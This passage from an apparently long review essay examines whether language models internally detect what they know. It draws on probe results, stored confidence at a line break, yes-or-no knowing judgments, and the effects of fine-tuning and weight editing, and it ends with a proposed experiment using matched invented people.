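| Model | Layer used | TriviaQA, probe | TriviaQA, text only | Cities, probe | Cities, text only | GSM8K, probe |
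|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.732 | 0.663 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.708 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.663 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.880 | 0.710 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.840 | 0.682 | 0.578 |

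The text-only classifier's judgments are purely cue-based, because it has no access to anything the language model has stored. On TriviaQA it did better than the probe for five of the six models, and a more flexible version did better for all six. So a signal that predicts accuracy on trivia questions doesn't have to come from the trace. On questions about cities, however, the probe did better for every model, so the activations contain something about the model's own abilities that the text-only classifier couldn't learn from the questions.

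That extra information could still be familiarity. When Mistral 7B was asked for people's years of birth, the correct answers with the highest scores were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne also got a very high score, but the model said 1892 instead of 1882. Someone who had heard of Milne but was unsure of the date might make the same mistake. Some models replied "I don't know" unprompted, and these replies had the lowest scores. The direction barely worked on maths problems, so it isn't a general signal that the model is about to be right.

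In most of the models, the probe's accuracy was low in early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. By then the model may already have started computing the answer. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained classifiers on activations from layer 18 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, taken at the last token of multiple-choice questions. The classifiers predicted better than chance which option the model would choose after writing out its reasoning. In the same model, the probe for correctness worked best earlier, at layer 14. The answer could still have been present before the signal of knowing, because the tasks differ and a result from one layer doesn't show where the answer first becomes readable.

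Similar probes work even when there is probably no single stored answer to detect. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe on the activations at the last token of a programming task, after removing the linear effect of prompt length. The probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. Unless the model had memorised the solutions, the probe must have relied on something like the difficulty of the task. Probes for factual questions may partly rely on difficulty too.

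Ferrando and colleagues found another direction, in layer 13 of 18 in an earlier 2B Gemma model, that separated right answers from wrong ones just before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this direction responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation. The model may therefore use the same direction to represent both information that isn't publicly known and gaps in its own knowledge.

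### Confidence that the model stores for later

A user can also ask a model how confident it is in an answer it has already given, which isn't a feeling of knowing because the answer comes first. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model computes its confidence when asked, or computes it earlier and stores it. Each prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer, a line break, a request for a confidence rating and a final colon, in that order. Information flows only forward in a transformer, so nothing at the line break can depend on the request that follows it.

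In Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, activations differ along certain directions between high and low confidence. Adding these directions at the line break raised or lowered the model's confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. Adding them at the final colon worked best in layers 30–35, and adding them at the token just after the line break had no effect.

The activations at the line break largely carry the model's confidence, not just the content of an answer that the model evaluates later, at the colon. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by taking these activations from a question on which the model had low confidence and putting them into a run on a question where it had high confidence. The rating fell, though the text was unchanged. When the model had high confidence on both questions, the swap caused only the slight disruption that any activations from another run would cause.

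They also blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer in layers around 22–28 changed the rating in about 20% of cases. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break in layers around 30–36 changed it in about 21%. Blocking the colon from attending directly to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. This suggests that the model assesses the answer at the line break, stores the result there and retrieves it to report a rating.

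Blocking had a modest effect, and only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, cutting the link from the colon to the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information had travelled through the many tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe stored confidence as the main route in their experiments, but not the only one. They found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers.

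Their results also limit how much signals at the end of a question can explain. Interfering with the last token before the answer had no effect on the later rating. A probe there explained only about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break. The probabilities the model had given its answer tokens explained only 10%, so the rating reflects more than how readily the model produced the answer. A model may have one signal that predicts whether it will be right and a separate assessment of what it has said. Koriat's students fit the second case, since they rated their chances of recognition after reporting letters.

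### Tracing a yes or a no

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked each model, "Can you answer this question correctly?" They measured its judgment as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so the text didn't have to contain an answer to the question. They then applied Meng and colleagues' method of restoring activations, but measured how much of the yes-or-no judgment returned rather than how much of the answer.

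In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. Fu and colleagues contrast this with about one-third for facts, and suggest that the model judges what it knows in a different way from recalling it. They took the figure for facts from Meng and colleagues' earlier work on models including GPT-2 XL, and didn't measure it in the Qwen models. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the last token of the subject's name had its largest effect in layer 15 of 48.

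The figures also describe different positions in the text. When Fu and colleagues separated the positions, restoring the question's tokens had most of its effect in early and middle layers. The effect at the tokens just before the reply rose mainly after two-thirds of the way through the layers. So the late peak seems to apply to the position where the model outputs yes or no, while the figure for facts applies to the name.

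A late effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model computes its output from the activations there. Kumaran and colleagues make the same point about the final colon in their experiment, where restoring late activations brought back nearly all of the original confidence. Suppose a model computes a signal of knowing at the name in layer 9, and attention copies it to the end of the prompt in layer 20. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt will then work only from layer 20 onwards. The late peak shows the layer at which the information reaches the end of the prompt, which can be later than the layer where the model first computes it.

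Facts can also reach the end of the prompt late. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that carry attributes there are in layers 18 and 20, about 70–77% of the way through the model. The gap between one-third and two-thirds may disappear if we compare when a fact and a judgment each reach that position. This comparison is also rough because the models differ, but both timings are for the same stage of the process.

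Two other findings suggest that the late peak has more to do with forming the report than with detecting knowledge. First, the peak also appears in the two smallest Qwen models, whose yes-or-no judgments were close to guessing (AUROC 0.519 and 0.529, compared with 0.724 to 0.819 for the larger models), so the peak alone isn't good evidence that a model is detecting what it knows. Second, in the 14B model, the late effect appeared whether the model's answer was right or wrong and whether it said yes or no, though this rests on at most three examples of each combination. Fu and colleagues conclude that the late signal doesn't simply track correctness, and they caution that its location depends on the prompt and on how the experimenter intervenes.

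They also compared how two kinds of training changed the 7B model's weights. Training on facts changed the shallow and middle layers more, while training on yes-or-no judgments changed mainly the deepest ones. This fits their view that judgment and recall are separate, but a model learning only when to print "yes" might change the same way.

In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write solutions to maths problems, cut each solution off at various points, and asked whether the model could solve the problem. As more of the solution was included, the judgments moved towards a firm yes or a firm no. Koriat's theory would predict such a change, because it ties judgments to what has already come to mind. However, the researchers compared these judgments with the model's own final yes or no, not with whether its solution was right, so they measured growing certainty rather than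 accuracy.

### The order of judgment and retrieval

The table puts the signals in order of depth.

| Signal | Position in the text | Depth | Was the attribute already there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name direction in Gemma 2 2B (Ferrando and colleagues) | end of the name | levels off at about layer 9 of 26 | probably, but not yet selected |
| Stored confidence in Gemma 3 27B (Kumaran and colleagues) | line break after the answer | about layers 21–28 of 62 | yes, the text contains the answer |
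| Correctness of the coming answer in six models (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | end of the question | levels off around the middle in most models | possibly |
| Yes-or-no judgment in Qwen2.5 (Fu and colleagues) | just before the reply | from about two-thirds | probably |

Layer depth alone does not reliably indicate which computation came first. Stored confidence appears in shallower layers than the yes-or-no judgment, but it appears after the model has produced a whole answer. Processing starts again at the first layer for each new token and can draw on what the model computed at earlier positions.

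Only the known-name direction plausibly precedes retrieval. In Gemma 2 2B it is available well before the heads in layers 18 and 20 select an attribute. It is less clear whether it also precedes the loading of attributes. The models that Hochman and colleagues tested had, on average, finished processing a name by about layer 5 or 8. If Gemma is similar, many attributes are already present at the name by layer 9, and the direction could reflect how much the name has brought up. It would then be close to what Koriat called accessibility, one step before the model settles on an answer.

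Those models took much longer with some facts, though, and some of Gemma's entity features appear as early as layer 4, so a signal of knowing might well come first for those facts. The best comparison would use one model and the same names to find the earliest layer where a signal of knowing appears and the earliest layer where the requested attribute can affect the answer.

Even then, the order would be conclusive only if the signal came first, because the model couldn't have computed the signal from an attribute it hadn't yet retrieved. If the attribute came first, the model might compute the signal from it or, separately, from how familiar the name is. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to change the stored fact while keeping the name just as familiar, and see whether the signal changes.

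## Whether that judgment follows the stored fact

Suppose a model has never learned Ilse Brandt's mother tongue, and a researcher adds only that fact to its weights. Before and after the change, the researcher asks the model, in the same words, "Do you know Ilse Brandt's mother tongue?" The answer should change from no to yes if the model's judgment depends on whether the fact is stored, and should stay no if it depends on how familiar the question is.

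The change has to add or remove a fact, but most edits replace one answer with another, such as German with French for Merkel. The model then has an answer both before and after the edit, so every theory predicts that it will still judge that it knows the answer.

Most researchers have changed hundreds or thousands of facts at once and measured the result with AUROC, which can fall for two reasons. Suppose a model scores how likely it is to know the answers to four questions, giving them 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and can answer only the first two. Every known question scores above every unknown one, so AUROC is 1. Now the model learns the answer to the fourth. If its scores don't change, the known questions have 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the unknown one has 0.3, and AUROC drops to 0.67. But AUROC would also drop if training had scrambled the scores. A lower AUROC shows that the judgment has failed to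 follow the facts, but not whether it stayed the same or got worse.

### Teaching facts and asking again

Fu and colleagues trained seven models on the answers to factual questions and compared the models' yes-or-no judgments before and after training. The last column gives the share of questions each model answered yes to, calculated from the error rates in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the judgment | Share of "yes" |
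|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.519 → 0.503 | 25% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.529 → 0.494 | 58% → 63% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.739 → 0.519 | 17% → 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.724 → 0.682 | 66% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.762 → 0.766 | 70% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.819 → 0.793 | 82% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% → 76% | 0.672 → 0.634 | 83% → 74% |

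All seven models could answer more questions after training, but only three gave yes judgments more often. AUROC fell in six of them. The 3B model gained the most knowledge, but its judgment also worsened the most. After training, it gave a yes judgment for 14% of the questions it got right and 18% of those it got wrong.

A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B used 5,000 TriviaQA questions for training and 1,000 others for testing. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the trained questions from 0.680 to 0.874, while AUROC fell from 0.702 to 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. After training, the model answered yes to almost everything, including the test questions, where its accuracy had fallen from 0.672 to 0.546. Its yes answers on the trained questions were usually correct, but they are not evidence that its judgment had followed the new facts, because it answered the test questions the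 same way.

Fu and colleagues also tried a gentler method. They sampled the model's own answers, replaced only the wrong words with the right ones (for example, Charlotte Brontë with Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*), and trained only on the answer words. Accuracy reached 0.966 on the trained questions and stayed near its original level on the test questions. Yet the model said yes to about 68% of the trained questions, down from about 81%. If the judgment didn't depend on the new facts at all, that figure would have stayed at 81%.

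Two ways of teaching one model the same answers shifted its judgments in opposite directions. The judgments seem to have depended more on how the training disturbed the model than on which facts it learned. The size of the effect also varied with the training settings. AUROC on the test questions fell from 0.688 to 0.519 in the main run of ordinary training, but three runs with a larger batch size averaged 0.627.

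### Training the judgment while the facts change

Fu and colleagues then tried to teach the model to keep its judgments up to date, using two adapters. The first held the new knowledge, and the researchers saved copies of it at several stages of training. They froze these copies and trained the second adapter to judge what the model knew at each stage.

Let κₜ be the knowledge adapter at checkpoint t, and φ the judgment adapter. The label y(q, t) is 1 if the model with κₜ answers question q correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. Training adjusts φ to minimise the average, over all questions and all checkpoints, of

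−log P(y(q, t) | q, κₜ, φ)

The same question can therefore have different labels at different checkpoints. Suppose the model gets it wrong at the first two of four checkpoints and right at the last two. The wording is identical each time, so a judgment based only on the words can do no better than predict a probability of 0.5, which gives a log loss of 0.69 per checkpoint. To do better, φ has to use something that differs between the checkpoints, and this can only come from the model's activations.

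This stops the judgment from depending on the question alone, but the judgment could still track something other than the individual fact. Late checkpoints answer nearly all the trained questions, so φ could do fairly well by combining a question's difficulty with a rough estimate of how far training has gone. A smaller study with one fixed judgment adapter fits this suspicion. The model tended to answer no too often at early checkpoints and, on test questions, yes too often at late ones. Under the gentler method, accuracy on test questions changes little, so a judgment that followed individual facts should have changed little there too.

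The method restored much of what the model had lost in the update. On the test questions, AUROC had fallen to 0.603 after the gentler training, and the judgment adapter raised it to 0.770. Four runs averaged 0.777. A further stage, which trained the model to judge and then either answer or explain why it couldn't, raised AUROC to 0.809. However, an existing method of training confidence reached 0.810 on the original model, before any update. Without more training, the full system also scored higher than the original model on three other sets of questions, with AUROCs of 0.810 against 0.768, 0.733 against 0.665, and 0.644 against 0.597.

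In a harder test, the researchers split the 5,000 questions into three parts and taught the parts one after another. They froze one judgment adapter after the first round and retrained another in each round.

| Round | Accuracy on the newly taught part | Test accuracy | Frozen adapter: AUROC | Frozen adapter: "yes" when wrong | Retrained adapter: AUROC | Retrained adapter: "yes" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
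| 1 | 0.575 → 0.972 | 0.659 | 0.798 | 45.5% | 0.798 | 45.5% |
| 2 | 0.676 → 0.938 | 0.644 | 0.776 | 68.8% | 0.800 | 20.2% |
| 3 | 0.631 → 0.938 | 0.661 | 0.754 | 75.2% | 0.797 | 19.5% |

The frozen adapter kept most of its ability to rank questions, but its output was yes for more and more of the questions the model got wrong. The judgment scores all come from the same 1,000 test questions, whose answers were not in any of the three parts. They show that a judgment can survive later updates, but not that it rises for a fact when the model learns that fact. Testing that would require comparing judgments about the newly taught questions before and after each round.

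### Invented facts and edited facts

In principle, invented facts give a cleaner test, because nothing about them is familiar to the model beforehand. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events. They then trained its judgment on TriviaQA alone and tested whether the improvement extended to the invented events.

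To train the judgment, the researchers made many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. They asked each copy a question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. A copy earned one point for answering correctly and one if its judgment matched whether the answer was correct. The researchers then moved the model's weights towards the changes that had scored best, and repeated the process.

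They measured judgment with d′, which compares how often a model says yes when it is right (H) with how often it says yes when it is wrong (F):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. If H is 69% and F is 31%, d′ is about 1. d′ is 0 for a model that outputs "yes" equally often in both cases, however many questions it gets right.

Learning the invented facts raised accuracy from 1.45% to 51.64% but did not improve the judgment, as d′ went from 0.23 to 0.20. After the judgment training on TriviaQA, d′ on the invented facts rose to 0.65, while accuracy was almost unchanged at 51.09%. Park and colleagues conclude that the model's reports now draw on its newly learned knowledge rather than on familiarity.

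This conclusion has two problems. First, the model had trained on the questions themselves, so the ones it could answer were probably also the ones whose wording it had seen. Second, although the fictional material was unfamiliar at the start, training on half of it made the model familiar with exactly the facts it learned.

The other problem is in the published figures. At the end, the model answered 48.91% of the questions wrongly, and its judgments matched its correctness 48.97% of the time. Always judging no would match 48.91% of the time. If the model had judged yes on half the questions it got wrong, a d′ of 0.65 would mean a match of about 62%. So unless one of the figures is mistaken, the model judged no on nearly every question about the invented events, and the rise in d′ comes from a few exceptions.

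The method clearly worked on real questions. With the same model, it raised d′ on TriviaQA from 0.20 to 0.93, and d′ also rose on three other question sets. Rewarding right answers alone raised d′ only to 0.24, though it barely raised accuracy either.

Weight edits come closer to changing one fact at a time. Fu and colleagues inserted 200 facts into a model using MEMIT, a version of Meng and colleagues' method that writes many facts at once. Accuracy on these facts rose from 3.5% to 64%, while AUROC fell from 0.594 to 0.553. The first AUROC is too imprecise to be of much use, with a standard error of about 0.11, because the model knew only seven of the facts. The second is more informative, because the edit had worked for 128 facts and failed for 72, and the model's judgment barely separated the two groups. For 1,000 unrelated questions, AUROC fell only from 0.726 to 0.709. The researchers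 don't report how often the model said yes to the 200 questions before and after the edit. With accuracy up by 60 points, that comparison would have been the most direct evidence available.

*CaseEdit* (2025) tracked how a single edit changed the probabilities a model gave to five possible answers. The model favored the original answer before the edit, giving it most of the probability, and favored the new one just as strongly afterwards. Its confidence in the new answer declined as further edits accumulated. But these answer probabilities would change with the edit even if the model had no separate judgment of what it knows.

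An edit may also fail to store a fact in the intended sense. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated versions of the edited statements, and the models still tended to give the inserted answer. For example, a model edited to say that Brandt's mother tongue is Frisian might also complete "Brandt's mother tongue is not" with "Frisian". The edit may do little more than make the model produce one word after a name. If the judgment doesn't reflect such an edit, the reason may be that the model hasn't gained a fact to detect.

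### A signal that rose with learning

The best evidence for a judgment that follows knowledge comes from a probe, not from the model's own reports. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave a model only the words "This document describes" and a name. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the name, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, to predict what share of questions about that person or thing the model would answer correctly. For a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the predictions correlated at 0.64 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.27 for the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page.

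They then trained the model on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject and applied the same probe without retraining it. They repeated this for 20 subjects. On average, accuracy on questions about the subject rose by 0.16 and the probe's score by 0.18.

Accuracy on other subjects fell, but the probe's scores for them hardly changed. To find out why, Gottesman and Geva picked 85 subjects for which accuracy had dropped (from 0.50 to 0.24 on average) but the probe's score had not (0.46 before, 0.49 after). When they copied the name's activations from an intermediate layer into the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The information was still present when the model processed the name, but the later layers no longer carried it through to the answer, so the probe's score still reflected what the model had stored but no longer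 predicted how accurately it would answer.

This resembles Hart's monitor in one respect, since the signal stayed high for knowledge the model had but could no longer produce. But the probe gives one score per subject, so it can't show whether the model knows a particular fact, such as which military academy Napoleon attended. Reading paragraphs about someone also makes the name more familiar, and the experiment had no comparison in which the model read just as much about a person without learning any answers. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, the model has probably already retrieved most of the attributes it associates with the name. A probe that measures how much has been retrieved fits Koriat's theory at least as well as Hart's.

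Signals of this kind also respond to wrong information. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared correct answers in Llama 3 8B with errors that drew on information about the subject and errors that did not. From the middle layers on, the activations at the last token spread apart for correct answers and for errors that drew on the subject, but stayed close together for the other errors. Activations like these can show that the model has used information about the subject, but not whether that information is right.

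### No reading, or a damaged one

In the update experiments, the models' own judgments failed to follow the facts. These judgments may never have depended on the stored facts, resting instead on things like the difficulty and familiarity of the question. It is also possible that training damaged an existing connection between the judgments and the stored facts.

Some damage clearly occurred, because under the gentler method AUROC fell on test questions that the model could answer about as well as before. A uniform shift in the model's willingness to say yes can't alone explain the drop, since it would leave the order of the questions, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

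Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found something similar for weight edits. He made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then tested facts he had not edited. In each test, a passage asserted an answer, often one that conflicted with what the model remembered. He measured the model's confidence by how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, the model should make few errors when it is most confident, so he averaged the error rate over all possible confidence cut-offs. With one carefully tuned editing method, this average rose by 0.107, compared with 0.005 for random weight changes of the same size. Yet the model's score on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, did not change.

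Anand measured how a model chooses between its memory and a document, which isn't quite a feeling of knowing. But the result shows that edits can disrupt a model's confidence about unedited facts without changing its answers. *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, which he cites, reports that edited models are underconfident about the edited facts.

Damage alone doesn't show what the judgment depended on before, because training could just as easily damage a judgment based on familiarity. A model that had been detecting its stored facts might have failed in the same way, so the update experiments are weaker evidence against direct access than they first appear. The recovery after judgment training is equally ambiguous. It shows that the updated model's activations contain enough information to predict its accuracy, but the model can learn to base a new judgment on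 any of that information, including familiarity.

One set of results favours the view that the judgment is based on cues. Fu and colleagues took 1,149 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly in all of 16 attempts. The model's trained judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41 when the wrong answers varied most and 0.81 when they were nearly all the same. Koriat's students behaved similarly on deceptive questions, for which a wrong answer came easily to mind.

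They also left the weights alone and changed the words before the question, after removing any context that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average judgment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0.408 |
| Unrelated words | 0.184 | 0.424 |
| Related words | 0.674 | 0.478 |
| Correct related sentences | 0.677 | 0.510 |
| Incorrect related sentences | 0.772 | 0.397 |

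This test reverses the decisive one by holding the stored fact fixed and varying the cue. A few unrelated words cut the judgment by more than two-thirds without reducing accuracy, and false sentences raised it more than true ones did. The researchers tested only the trained judgment, so the training may have created this sensitivity. Even so, a judgment that changes this much while the weights stay the same can't be a pure reading of what the weights hold.

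### Does a mid-pass judgment read the trace?

In Hart's theory, the judgment responds to the trace. The probe's signal at the name does so in the loosest sense, since it rose when the model learned about a subject. Nobody has shown that it responds to a single fact, or that it still rises when familiarity is held constant. The models' own yes-or-no reports did not reliably follow new facts in any experiment unless the researchers also trained the reports, and even then there is no evidence that they follow individual facts.

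Under the theory, the judgment also doesn't need retrieval. The known-name signals meet this requirement only if loading attributes at the name doesn't count as retrieval. No experiment has shown a signal that occurs before the loading and changes with the stored fact.

The evidence mostly suggests that the judgment is inferred from the cue. Known-name signals are the same whatever the user asks next, and on trivia questions a classifier given only the wording usually predicted accuracy as well as a probe did.

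So the mid-pass judgments found so far are better described as measures of how familiar a name is, or how much information it has brought up, than as readings of the trace in Hart's sense. They are useful because models usually store more facts about names that score highly.

How much a better result could change this verdict depends on what a trace is. If each fact has its own trace, a signal should count as a reading when removing that trace lowers the signal for that fact and leaves the signals for other facts unchanged. That test is too strict if facts are stored on top of one another, because removing the fact of Merkel's mother tongue should also disturb the signals for facts with similar keys, such as Macron's mother tongue. The signal would then be, at best, a reading of the shared store.

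If a trace is only the capacity to recall, the judgment is one more response to the question. It can vary with the capacity to answer, but it has nothing else to detect. A signal for a fact that the question can't retrieve would count against this view, as when a model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob but can't name Bob's wife.

The match-strength view is the most favourable to mid-pass judgments. On this view, a known-name signal can count as direct access to a stored name, but a signal counts as access to the fact only if it depends on the link between the question and the answer.

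### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better test would use matched pairs of invented people. The training texts would name one person's mother tongue and mention the other's just as often without naming it, as in "Ilse Brandt spoke her mother tongue at home." Both names, and the words of the question, would then be equally familiar. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.04, small enough to detect a modest effect.

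The researcher would fit a probe for knowing, using data on other people, and then leave it unchanged. She would then edit the weights, either to add Frisian as Brandt's mother tongue or to remove a mother tongue the model had learned for someone else. She would record the probe's score at every layer. She would also find the earliest layer where another probe can decode the language, or where copying the activations into another run makes the model produce it. If the edit changes the score before that layer, the change could not easily come from the retrieved answer.

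She would need several controls. The known-name signal should stay the same after the edit, since otherwise the edit has also changed familiarity. Neither an edit to another fact about Brandt, such as her height, nor a random change of the same size should change the judgment about her language. The probe should still rank unedited facts correctly, which would rule out general damage. She would also need negated questions to check that the edit had stored more than a tendency to say "Frisian".

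| If the judgment depends on | Add the language, keep familiarity the same | Make the question more familiar, add no language | Strengthen a wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| the stored fact, detected before retrieval | rises before the language can be decoded | stays the same | stays the same, or rises if any stored answer counts |
| the familiarity of the question | stays the same | rises early | stays the same |
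| what the question brings up | rises once the language, or part of it, can be decoded | rises only if more candidates come up | rises as much as for the right language |

The result in the first column would be hard to get even if direct access existed. An edit like Meng and colleagues' changes a layer so that its output leads to "Frisian". The language may therefore be decodable as soon as the edit has any effect, which would leave no earlier layer at which a signal could respond to the edit.

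A negative result could also mislead. In the earlier example of a small network, the signal about the answer was cᵀKc, where K holds its own copy of information about B, the weights that lead to the answer. If an experimenter sets B to zero and leaves K alone, the question retrieves nothing, but the signal is still 32. Ordinary training could have changed both together, so a real monitor might track facts that the model learns from text but not facts that someone edits in. The researcher should therefore add the missing languages for some people by editing the model, and for others by training it further on a few sentences. She should also train the model on the same number of new sentences about the second group's matched partners, without mentioning a language.
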